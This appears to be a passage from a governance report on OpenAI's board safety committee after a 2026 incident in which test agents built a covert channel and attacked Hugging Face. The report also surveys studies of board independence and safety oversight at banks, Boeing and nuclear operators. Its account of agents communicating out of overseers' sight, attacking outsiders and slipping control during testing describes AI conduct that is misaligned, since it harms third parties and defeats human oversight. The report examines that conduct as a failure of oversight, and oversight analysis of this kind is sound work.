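| July 5–8 | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage the agents caused, and testing restarts | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI is regularly briefing it on new controls |
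| July 24 | OpenAI promises to publish a technical report | It is overseeing OpenAI's review |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes the report | OpenAI had promised to go over the findings with it |
| Early September | OpenAI releases its Astra model | It had the final say on the release |

OpenAI (2026) reported the briefings in its July announcement, and Fortune (2026) published the statement about overseeing the review. Not For Private Gain, writing in September after the technical report came out, could not establish whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier failures.

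The safety committee may have heard nothing because the people who would have told it did not understand the problem. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the agents had built a way to communicate, although another team had seen signs of it in May. A committee that relied on those leaders for information would have known no more than they did. OpenAI says it discovered the agents' activity through a monitoring alert on July 19, so the committee could hardly have learned of the attack until days after it ended.

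OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a committee that mainly reviews models before release would not normally have come across it. But Paragraph 9 covers development, which means the committee had the authority to ask about testing.

Part-time directors can set rules for all tests, even though they can't approve each one. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. The committee was well within its powers to require monitoring for every hacking test. Such a rule would also have been easy to write before the incident, if any member had known that these tests were running unmonitored.

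### After the attack

OpenAI locked away the model responsible, delayed some of its training, isolated its test environments more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring. These measures are substantial, but it is unclear whether the committee demanded any of them. Executives can choose controls themselves and then brief the directors, without the directors having to decide anything.

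Astra's release is a better test of the committee, because it came within weeks of the report and the committee could have stopped it. OpenAI had classified Astra as having critical hacking capabilities. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework had no safeguards for models at that level, and OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached it. In August, the company announced that it would update the framework and was slowing its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

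The committee could have held Astra back until the new safeguards were written down and tested. It evidently allowed the release, perhaps on strict conditions or on none. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of its safety practices. Christiano joined the committee after the release, so he had no part in the decision.

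OpenAI continued to disclose incidents in which its agents had misbehaved, and the total rose from 19 by October 16, according to Fortune, to 27 by mid-November. But Xinhua reports that OpenAI had acknowledged to California's investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Many of the undisclosed cases may have been minor, but the gap still matters for judging the committee because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those 80-plus cases the committee's members had heard about.

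California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing the state's investigation. It names both the Foundation and the Group as defendants, so the state is trying to hold the charity responsible for the business it controls. No court has ruled on these allegations.

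The state sued under California's unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, which could apply to any company, rather than for breach of the 2025 memorandum. The penalty of up to $2,500 per violation would mean little to OpenAI unless there were a huge number of violations, so a court order to change its testing would probably matter more. The complaint also quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which it attributes to current and former employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement, so the state may be using a committee member's warning against the Foundation.

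OpenAI could still describe the safety committee's role in these events in its first annual report on the mission. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to explain in that report when the committee learned of each incident, how it responded, and when it had delayed or halted a release.

### Staff, time and information

Whitmer warned in November 2025 that it would be "a big failure mode" to leave the committee's work to four part-time directors without staff. Ten months later, his coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help supervise the Group. The Foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes but had no chief executive.

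Paragraph 13 requires the Group to give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The coalition valued the Foundation's stake in the Group at close to $200 billion, so the Foundation can also afford to hire its own experts. If the committee still has no staff, the directors have chosen not to provide them, which is hard to excuse.

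It would be better for the committee to hire its own staff than to borrow the Group's. An engineer on loan from the Group would have to criticise colleagues and then return to working with them. The committee needs at least a few people who can read test results, question researchers and report to it alone. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Somebody has to decide which of those messages and files the directors should see, and at present that person probably works for Altman.

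The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). If the newspaper is right, then in the same month as the attack, the committee lost some of the people whose assessments it depends on.

Employees can also take their concerns directly to directors, but that became harder in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A week later, they wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The researchers denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's rules as they understood them. Their letter gives only their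 side of the dispute.

Encouragingly, Balesni wrote in the letter that he had discussed his work on keeping AI systems easy to monitor with board members as well as executives, so at least some directors were hearing directly from safety researchers. If the firings convince other researchers that such contact is dangerous, the committee will lose one of its few independent sources of information, whatever OpenAI's reasons for dismissing the three.

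OpenAI's main answer has been to bring in outside assessors. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on site to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The fired researchers had asked for this kind of access. The assessors could make up for much of the committee's shortage of staff if they report to it directly, but they would help less if their findings reached it only through the executives.

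### If the executives refused

Critics still doubt that the Foundation will stand up to the company. The *Report Card* finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and a coalition quoted by the Economic Security Project has asked California to examine whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight. As far as is publicly known, the safety committee has not yet had to enforce a decision that the executives opposed.

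If the safety committee ordered a halt to a release and Altman went ahead anyway, the Foundation could sue the Group under their contract or replace the Group's directors. Either step would need the support of the Foundation's board, where nine of the eleven members are also directors of the Group. California could go to court without waiting for the board because OpenAI has agreed in the memorandum that the committee has the power to halt releases, whereas the 2023 board had no such agreement to rely on.

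The staff would probably react differently too. In 2023 they were defending a popular leader and a share sale, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Delaying a model would leave Altman in charge and the company intact, though it might reduce the value of their shares just before a stock market listing. Some of them would welcome a delay. According to Korbak and his co-authors, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

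## What research on other companies shows about independent directors and crises

OpenAI's board has lost one public fight with its chief executive, and one case is not enough to tell how much the directors' independence mattered. Economists have studied thousands of other boards, almost all at listed companies. They usually judge a board by the company's profits and share price, and by whether the directors dismiss a chief executive who performs badly.

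### Do companies with more independent directors perform better?

Researchers have found surprisingly little evidence that they do. Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, compared more than 900 large American companies over about ten years. They subtracted the proportion of insiders on each board from the proportion of independent directors, then looked for a link with profits, growth and stock returns. Companies with low profits tended to add independent directors, but companies with more independent boards did no better than others. (A law journal published the final version in 2002.)

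Troubled companies often look for new directors, so a comparison like this can make independent directors seem less useful than they are. The data also predate the early 2000s, when stock exchanges began requiring an independent majority at most listed companies. From 2003 to 2007, greater independence was associated with better operating performance.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used those reforms to get around the problem. Some companies had to add outside directors whether they were doing well or badly, while others already complied. They also estimated how hard each company was for an outsider to understand, using the number of stock analysts who followed it, how much the analysts' profit forecasts differed and how wrong the forecasts were. Adding outsiders improved performance at companies that were easy to understand and worsened it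 at those that were hard to understand. These gains and losses could cancel out, which may be why Bhagat and Black found no overall effect.

Analysts' forecasts are only a rough guide to what directors can learn, because directors can ask for internal documents. Congress also introduced other accounting reforms around the same time, and these may have affected some companies more than others.

Some companies met the new requirement without replacing anyone. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) explains that the rules' definition of independence let them reclassify existing directors as independent. Their boards then counted as more independent, but the directors had the same loyalties as before. OpenAI's board could do something similar, since it decides which of its own members are independent.

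The finding about information applies to AI companies better than the others do, because it doesn't depend on a company having public shareholders. A leading AI developer is very hard for an outsider to understand. Its most capable models may be unreleased, and a director needs technical knowledge to tell a worrying test result from a harmless one. Part-time directors without their own staff are in roughly the position where Duchin and colleagues found that outsiders made financial performance worse. Giving directors staff, or appointing people who can understand the research themselves, should therefore help more than adding another distinguished outsider. But the study didn't measure safety, so it is only a reasonable guess that poorly informed directors are also worse at supervising it.

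### Banks in the crisis of 2008

The economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach suggested in 2003 that a board's independence should matter mainly for rare decisions or in a crisis. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) tested this idea in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* on 296 banks, brokerages and insurers in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets.

The researchers recorded the makeup of each board in December 2006 and followed the companies' shares until September 2008, just before the largest government rescues. The average company lost 29% of its stock market value, and companies with more independent boards did worse, even after the researchers allowed for differences in size, debt, industry and country.

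Erkens and colleagues found no sign that the poor returns came from independent directors pushing managers to take more risk for the shareholders' benefit. They checked two measures of risk from before the crisis, the volatility of each company's shares and its estimated likelihood of default. However, companies with more independent boards had raised more money during the crisis by selling new shares. When the researchers excluded the companies that had done so, the link between independence and poor returns was no longer statistically significant.

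Selling shares when the price is low is expensive for existing shareholders, because the buyers get part of the company cheaply. But it makes the company safer for its creditors. In the three days around these announcements, share prices fell and so did the cost of insuring the companies' debt. Companies that raised additional capital were less likely to disappear from the stock exchange during the crisis than similar companies that didn't, though the two groups did about equally well afterwards.

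The study defines independence crudely, counting any director who isn't a full-time employee, so a retired chief executive or the current one's brother would qualify. By this definition, 82% of the directors on the average board were independent. The study didn't assess whether raising the capital was the right decision, and it cautions that smaller financial companies might be different.

Still, this is encouraging for people who want AI companies' directors to accept financial losses for the sake of safety. Judged only by shareholders' returns, the independent directors failed, but the banks' lenders would probably disagree. However, the directors accepted those shareholder losses to help the company survive, which most of its managers and staff presumably wanted too. An AI company's directors may have to cost both the shareholders and the company money to protect people outside it, and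 the study contains no evidence that independent directors will do that.

### Friends of the chief executive

Perhaps independence seems to matter so little because many of the directors in these studies are only formally independent. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied very large American companies and checked directors for social ties to the chief executive as well as the usual financial and family ties. They looked for things the two had in common, such as having gone to the same university, served in the military or come from the same region.

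The study found that 87% of boards were independent by the usual test, but only 62% were still independent once social ties were counted. The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less, linked pay more closely to performance and were more likely to dismiss them for poor performance.

People who share a background, such as having attended the same university, may never have met. Companies that choose directors from the chief executive's world may also differ in other ways that affect pay. But the results suggest that Delaware's judges are missing something when they look for a tie as strong as a jointly owned aeroplane. Across many boards, weaker ties seem to affect pay, even though judges have good reason not to disqualify a particular director because of a shared university.

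Friendship should also influence directors at private companies and companies with a mission, since its effect doesn't depend on a stock exchange listing. The effect may be stronger in AI, where many leading figures have worked together or funded one another's projects. But friendship doesn't determine how any one director will vote. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and he voted to dismiss Altman.

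### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

A director can also feel loyal to a chief executive they had never met before, because the chief executive helped them get the seat. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors who join after the chief executive takes office "co-opted", even if they pass every test of independence. Their measure is simple:

**Co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors**

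The score ranges from 0, if every director joined the board before the chief executive took office, to 1, if none did. It averaged 0.47 for companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American companies, from 1996 to 2010. About 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office held only about a third of the seats.

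Coles and colleagues then examined how much more likely chief executives were to lose their jobs after poor share returns. The link between returns and dismissal had a strength of 1.33 on their scale at a company with average co-option, 0.48 at a company one standard deviation above average (co-option of 0.79), and only 0.09 at a company with a fully co-opted board. Pay and capital spending also rose with co-option. The proportion of independent directors explained little of this by itself, but independent directors who had joined before the chief executive were associated with stricter supervision.

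Successful chief executives tend to stay longer, and more directors join during their tenure, so they could have high co-option scores without any favouritism. The researchers adjusted for tenure and got similar results. They also studied companies that had to appoint new independent directors under the exchange rules of 2002. At most of those companies the chief executive was already in office, so the new directors counted as co-opted. The reform therefore increased co-option, although it was meant to make boards more independent, and the effects of co-option were broadly the same.

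The weakest part of the study is its definition of a forced departure. Companies rarely admit that they have fired someone, so the study counts every departure before the age of 60 as forced. This rule counts early voluntary retirements as firings and misses firings of people aged 60 or older.

Later researchers disagree about whether co-option is always bad. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, describes some studies in which co-opted directors protect managers at shareholders' expense and others in which that protection can be useful. In *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, Miah and Hasan (2025) found that co-opted boards adopt more defences against takeovers, which removes a source of outside discipline. They also associate such boards with higher pay for managers and poor financial performance. Better governance and more diversity among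 directors and managers reduced the harm.

*The bright side of co‐opted boards*, however, links co-option to more innovation, mainly where the co-opted directors are independent. Managers who worry less about losing their jobs can take on research that might fail. This helps most companies, but it is less reassuring at an AI developer, where directors are supposed to block some of the risks a confident chief executive wants to take.

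### OpenAI's co-option score

Altman became chief executive in 2019. *Non-profit motives*, an article written during the crisis of November 2023, lists the six directors on the board when it dismissed him. Only Helen Toner had joined after he took the job, so OpenAI's share of co-opted directors was one in six, or 0.17, far below the average for listed companies. The board did dismiss him, as the theory would predict, but Toner, the only co-opted director by this measure, voted against him.

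The score today depends on the board and on whether Altman's tenure starts in 2019 or with his return in November 2023.

| Board | Directors | Tenure counted from 2019 | Tenure counted from his return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal, November 2023 | 6 | 1 of 6 = 0.17 | Does not apply |
| After the deal for his return | 3 | 2 of 3 = 0.67 | 0 of 3 = 0 |
| OpenAI Foundation, December 2026 | 11 | 9 of 11 = 0.82 | 8 of 11 = 0.73 |
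| OpenAI Group, December 2026 | 9 | 7 of 9 = 0.78 | 6 of 9 = 0.67 |

In the last column, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers count as arriving with Altman because they joined under the same deal. If they count as arriving after him, that column matches the one before it. Altman never counts as his own appointee in the table, although he rejoined the board after resuming his job.

If Altman's tenure is counted from 2019, the Group's score is about one standard deviation above the average for listed companies. In the study, boards with scores that high were much less likely to dismiss the CEO after poor returns. Adam D'Angelo is the only current outside director who joined before 2019, so independent directors who are not co-opted hold one of the Group's nine seats (11%), compared with about a third at the average company.

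These figures probably overstate Altman's power. The measure infers who chose a director from when the director joined, which works best if the chief executive usually influences appointments. At OpenAI, both sides of the dispute had to agree on Taylor and Summers. The resulting three-person board scores either 0 or 0.67, depending on a technicality about dates, and neither describes a compromise very well.

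Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman joined on the day Altman returned to the board, so he had no vote on their appointments. Paul Christiano joined later, after OpenAI had promised to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation introduced him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". The measure counts all three as co-opted and does not distinguish them from a director who was an old friend of Altman's.

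A fairer count would include only the directors who joined while Altman had a vote. That is six of the Foundation's eleven directors and four of the Group's nine, which gives scores of 0.55 and 0.44, close to the average for listed companies. But the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 also scored at least 0.5 by this count, because he had been a director since OpenAI's early days and all three outside directors who dismissed him had joined while he was on the board.

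The measure is even less useful at a company whose founder still runs it. At Anthropic, every director except Dario and Daniela Amodei joined after Dario became chief executive, so the measure would count all the others as co-opted, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose several of them. The insight behind the measure still applies to companies like these, because people tend to feel grateful to whoever gave them a job. But using the measure there would require first finding out who appointed each director.

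### Directors who leave after a failure, or before one

*Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* (Srinivasan, 2005) examines what happens to outside directors after their company admits its accounts were wrong. It covers 409 companies that corrected their reported earnings between 1997 and 2001, and more than 2,000 of their outside directors, according to Chicago Booth's *The Ramifications of Restatements*.

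Over the next three years, director turnover was 48% at companies that had overstated their earnings. It was 33% at companies that had performed similarly but had not needed to correct their accounts, so poor performance alone doesn't explain the difference. Turnover was 28% at companies whose corrected earnings were higher than the original ones. Few directors suffered much from lawsuits or regulators, but those at companies that had overstated their earnings also lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards. Audit committee members and directors of companies that had made more serious errors fared worse.

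Srinivasan interprets this as a penalty to the directors' reputations, which seems right, though some may have left to distance themselves from the company. His figures also can't show whether the threat of losing seats makes directors more careful beforehand.

His results would be a misleading guide to OpenAI. The directors in his sample mostly lost their seats after failing to notice a problem, but Toner and Tasha McCauley lost theirs because they acted on one. Directors of AI companies may well face the same penalty for failure, but they can also lose their seats for acting on problems, which is part of their job.

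Some directors also leave before bad news becomes public. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) studied independent directors who left listed companies unexpectedly. Afterwards, the companies had worse profits and stock returns, made worse acquisitions, and were more likely to correct their accounts, be sued by shareholders or suffer an extreme fall in their share price. Share prices fell when the companies announced the departures, which suggests that investors expected trouble.

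Losing a good director could cause such problems, or the director could have foreseen them and left. To separate these explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at companies where an independent director had died, which is just as sudden but not timed by the director. If the loss itself caused the trouble, companies should have done just as badly after a death. The evidence better fitted the idea that directors who leave unexpectedly have anticipated trouble. *More than solely reactive* applies the same idea to audit committee members who leave companies with misstated accounts.

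Deaths are rare, so this evidence is only suggestive. An unexpected resignation may also have nothing to do with trouble at the company, so an outsider can learn very little from a single departure. Larry Summers, for example, resigned suddenly from OpenAI's board in November 2025 because of his contact with Jeffrey Epstein.

A director's resignation is also harder to spot as a warning at a private company. Listed American companies must disclose a resignation within four business days and describe certain disagreements behind it. Private companies have no such duty and can delay the announcement.

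On a small board, a departure can also help cause the trouble that follows. Three directors left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, leaving six, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. An average from a study of large listed companies, whose boards typically have nine or ten members, is a poor guide to a six-member board, where one director can change the outcome.

### A chief executive who was doing well

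Most of these studies measure success by profits or share prices. By those measures, Altman was doing extremely well in November 2023. Investors were eager to buy employees' shares, and a researcher using Coles and colleagues' method would have seen no reason for the board to dismiss him. The directors complained that they couldn't trust what he told them, a problem that doesn't affect a share price until much later, if ever.

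The estimates of how strictly boards respond to bad results therefore don't apply to a company with a mission. Its directors may have to dismiss a chief executive when the company is doing well financially, or hold back a popular product. None of the researchers measured how often independent directors do either, or whether doing so protects people outside the company.

The studies of dismissals also treat a chief executive's departure as final. This is reasonable for most listed companies, where staff may object but keep working. A study that recorded only the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman on a Friday would have classed its directors as unusually strict, although a staff revolt got him reinstated by the following Tuesday night.

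## How banks, aircraft makers, nuclear operators and clinical trials do it

AI developers now ask some of their directors to protect people who own no shares in the company. Banks, aircraft makers, nuclear operators and drug companies have long relied on outsiders to do this. Most of their current rules followed serious failures of a kind that studies of profits and share prices leave out.

### Who approves a bank's directors

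In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) and national regulators assess the directors of the largest banks. They look at each person's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and at whether the board as a whole has enough knowledge. Three recent years in a relevant senior job are normally enough for an outside director, and regulators look more closely at anyone with less. The ECB can refuse a candidate, require training or remove a sitting director.

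European guidelines distinguish independence, which means having no disqualifying ties, from "independence of mind", which means challenging colleagues and resisting groupthink. Every bank director, including executives, needs independence of mind. It is close to acting independently in practice, and a regulator can hardly judge it before the director has attended any meetings.

Britain's regulators must approve a bank's chair, its senior independent director and the chairs of its main committees before they start work. For other outside directors, the bank does its own checks and notifies the regulators. Everyone who needs approval has a written statement of their responsibilities. When the bank breaks the rules in one person's area, the regulators can punish that person if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament introduced this regime after the 2008 financial crisis,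 when senior bankers often escaped blame because a committee had made the decision.

Vetting doesn't always work. In 2010, under the previous regime, Britain's regulator accepted Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little experience of banking, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank turned out to be £1.5 billion short of capital.

American regulators set expectations for a bank's board as a whole. They generally don't approve a healthy bank's directors in advance, though they can object to new directors at a troubled bank and remove people for serious misconduct. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks, expects the boards of large ones to set limits on risk, demand the information they need, hold executives to account and protect the independence of the risk and audit staff. A large bank's risk committee must have an outside chair and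 at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex company. An AI developer could easily copy the experience requirement by requiring at least one member of its safety committee to have experience testing advanced models.

Regulators have been loosening this supervision. In November 2025 the Fed changed its ratings so that a large bank rated deficient in governance can still count as well managed if its capital and liquidity are sound and the deficiency isn't severe. In December the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to apply its strictest governance standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. Britain's Treasury proposed in July 2025 to let banks fill some senior posts without prior approval. Supporters argue that supervisors focused too much on procedure and too little on financial risk, but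 the worst recent failure of an American bank's board happened at Wells Fargo while the bank was financially sound.

### Wells Fargo and the limit on its growth

Wells Fargo's staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. Regulators fined the bank in 2016, and John Stumpf, its chairman and chief executive, left. The board then commissioned an inquiry, which found little fault with the directors. Stephen Sanger, the lead independent director from 2012 to 2016 and by then chairman, said the board "took the appropriate actions with the information it had", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Warren Keeps Pressure on Wells*.

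In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until its governance improved (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank had $1.95 trillion in assets at that point, according to American Banker's *Fed drops hammer on Wells Fargo as four board members ousted*. It could still take deposits and make loans. The Fed made every director sign the order and sent each a letter confirming that the board had fallen short during the period of the consumer abuses.

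Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors that year, a milder penalty than it sounds. Three of the four already planned to retire, and the bank had elected six new independent directors in 2017, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Bans Wells Fargo From Growing After Repeat Scandals* (2018).

The Fed also wrote to Stumpf and Sanger, who had led the old board. According to the letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018), Stumpf had continued to support the sales goals and the executives most responsible for the abuses. The letter to Sanger, Michael Gibson's *Accountability as Lead Independent Director of Wells Fargo & Company Board* (2018), explains what a regulator expects of an independent director. Gibson wrote that Sanger's job was to give an "alternative view" and, when necessary, act as a check on the executives.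 Sanger knew about the sales problems but did not appear to have started any serious investigation or led the other directors in pressing for more information.

Sanger's defence and the Fed's criticism could both be right, because a board can act sensibly on the information it has and still fail by not asking for more. Nobody accused Sanger of having a tie to Stumpf that should have disqualified him.

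Wells Fargo explained that the order gave its board 60 days to submit a plan for supervising the bank better, after which outside reviewers would check the work. The bank expected the first review by September 2018, but the growth limit lasted more than seven years. In a March report, House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2020) concluded that the board had still not held senior managers accountable, and that some of the bank's leaders cared more about getting the limit lifted than about fixing the problems. The chair, Elizabeth Duke, and another director, James Quigley, resigned shortly before they were due to testify to Congress. Duke was an outsider and a former Fed governor, so she had both independence and expertise.

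The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the bank's growth limit in June 2025, after outside assessments and its own review. That month, House Financial Services Committee Democrats sent the Fed a list of the bank's other penalties, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026.

The growth limit cost shareholders money every year that supervision stayed weak, which the four departures alone could not have done. A comparable penalty for an AI developer would be a limit on the computing power it uses for training until outside reviewers were satisfied with its board. But seven years is a very long time in AI, and a developer could do a lot of damage at its existing size.

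### *Marchand v. Barnhill* and the duty to monitor safety

Stockholders can also hold a board to account in court. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware's courts have recognised that directors have a duty to oversee the company, which they breach if they make no real effort to find out whether it is breaking the law or endangering people. Stockholders almost never won such cases until the ice cream maker Blue Bell had a fatal listeria outbreak in 2015.

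Inspectors had been finding problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons. The company's own tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew about the tests, but the stockholder who sued alleged that the board did not. The minutes for 2014 record only one discussion of food safety, when a manager reported that an outside audit "went well". Three people died, and Blue Bell recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its workers.

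Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up and use a board-level system for monitoring the company's central risks. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. According to the complaint, its board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The directors answered that government inspectors visited the plants and that the company had safety manuals. Strine replied that this showed managers following routine requirements, not the board monitoring anything.

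The duty is narrow, because a stockholder has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. A board can design its own system, and directors usually win if they have a relevant committee or receive regular reports, even when those fail to prevent a disaster. Strine ruled before any trial, so he took the allegations as true and decided only that the case could continue.

The ruling also adds to the Delaware cases on friendship described earlier. The stockholder's claims against the managers could go ahead only if eight directors were unable to judge them impartially, and the lower court had counted seven. Strine counted W.J. Rankin as the eighth. Rankin was a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. He had once voted against the chief executive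 on whether one person should hold both that job and the chairmanship. Strine thought that suing a friend was much harder than outvoting him, and dismissing one is probably much harder too.

Safe models are plausibly as central to an AI developer's business as safe ice cream was to Blue Bell's. If a stockholder accused OpenAI's directors of having no oversight system, they could point to their safety committee. They would be more exposed to liability if they received a serious warning and did nothing. But directors who hear no warnings can't consciously ignore them, so the duty of oversight gives a board a strong reason to create a reporting system and a weaker reason to make sure it works.

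### Boeing's board before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors, and Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, applied Strine's reasoning to aircraft safety. Like Strine, she took the stockholders' allegations as true, though much of their account drew on Boeing's own records.

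Most of Boeing's directors came from outside the company, and many were political insiders or executives with financial expertise. None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX before regulators grounded the plane. Employees' complaints went to an internal safety group that had no way to report to the directors. Three people at the 2011 meeting where the board approved the redesign recalled that no director asked how larger engines might affect safety. A former director said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

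After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the planes would have a fatal accident every two to three years. Yet the risk update that Boeing's audit committee received in December 2018 did not list product safety among the year's compliance risks. David Calhoun, a director since 2009 who became chief executive after the crashes, later said the board had "never seriously questioned" his predecessor's strategy, partly because the company was doing so well. Directors at a fast-growing AI developer could easily fail to question its strategy for the same reason.

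Zurn let stockholders pursue claims that Boeing's directors had set up no system for monitoring safety and that they had then ignored the warning of the first crash. She dismissed the claims against the company's officers and a claim about the departing chief executive's pay. *Boeing* (2021), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, put the ruling in a series of cases in which independent directors might have to pay personally for such failures.

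Boeing's directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers agreed to pay to the company, less the lawyers' fees, according to The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*. The families of the dead received nothing from the settlement because the suit was over the harm to Boeing.

The other terms changed how the board worked. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by one of the stockholders' law firms, lists the main ones:

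- At least three directors must have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and Boeing had to add one such director.
- The chief executive can't also chair the board.
- The heads of aerospace safety and compliance must report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, which Boeing had created after the crashes.
- An ombudsperson hears employees' safety concerns for at least five years.

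These reforms did not prevent the next failure. In January 2024, when the safety committee was more than four years old, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held the panel in place.

In March 2024, Boeing (2024) announced that Calhoun would step down as chief executive and that the independent chair, Larry Kellner, would leave the board. Kellner had overseen the creation of the safety committee and led the recruitment of seven new independent directors. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 planes a month until October 2025. Like the limit on Wells Fargo's growth, the cap gave shareholders a financial reason to want better safety.

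The board has changed a great deal since the crashes. Boeing's 2026 *Proxy Statement* lists 11 of its 12 nominees for director as independent and eight as having safety expertise. One of the newest, Bradley Tilden, used to run the airline whose plane lost the panel. Two of the 12, Robert Bradway and Lynn Good, were defendants in the 2021 case. A board may want to keep a few directors who remember its mistakes, as OpenAI's did with Adam D'Angelo, but those directors also have the most reason to defend the old board's decisions.

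Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires at least three members, all independent and "to the extent possible" with relevant expertise. The board elects them every year and can remove them at any time. The committee can only review and recommend, so it has less formal power than OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release. But Boeing's charter is more specific than anything OpenAI has published about what its safety committee must be told and by whom. Boeing's chief engineer and head of aerospace safety must make sure the committee is told about every significant safety event since its last meeting. They and others can also speak to the committee in private, and it can hire outside experts at the company's expense.

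Boeing (2026) has a better procedure than OpenAI for deciding who is independent. If its written standards don't cover a director's relationship with the company, only directors who meet those standards may decide whether the relationship compromises that director's independence. Paragraph 15 of OpenAI's memorandum with California leaves that decision to the whole board.

### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

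American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends inspectors to each plant about every two years to watch the work closely and grade the plant. The inspectors include experienced staff from other companies' plants. INPO reports its findings to the company's chief executive, who normally passes them to the board or to its nuclear committee, if it has one. INPO doesn't vet the directors themselves. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

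INPO can't dismiss anyone, but its opinion is influential. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already criticised the plant, and early in 1988 it sent the owner a scathing assessment of the company's senior management. The company's two top executives soon left. Other operators had good reason to support INPO, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

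The model is attractive for AI mainly because it gives a board information from experts who don't work for its chief executive. The assessors OpenAI invited in November 2026 could do the same for its safety committee. But AI developers would find it harder than nuclear operators to let each other's engineers in. A visiting engineer from Anthropic could learn a great deal at OpenAI, whereas nuclear operators rarely compete for customers and have few secrets to steal.

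INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it.

### TEPCO after Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the site, but executives asked for more study instead of building defences.

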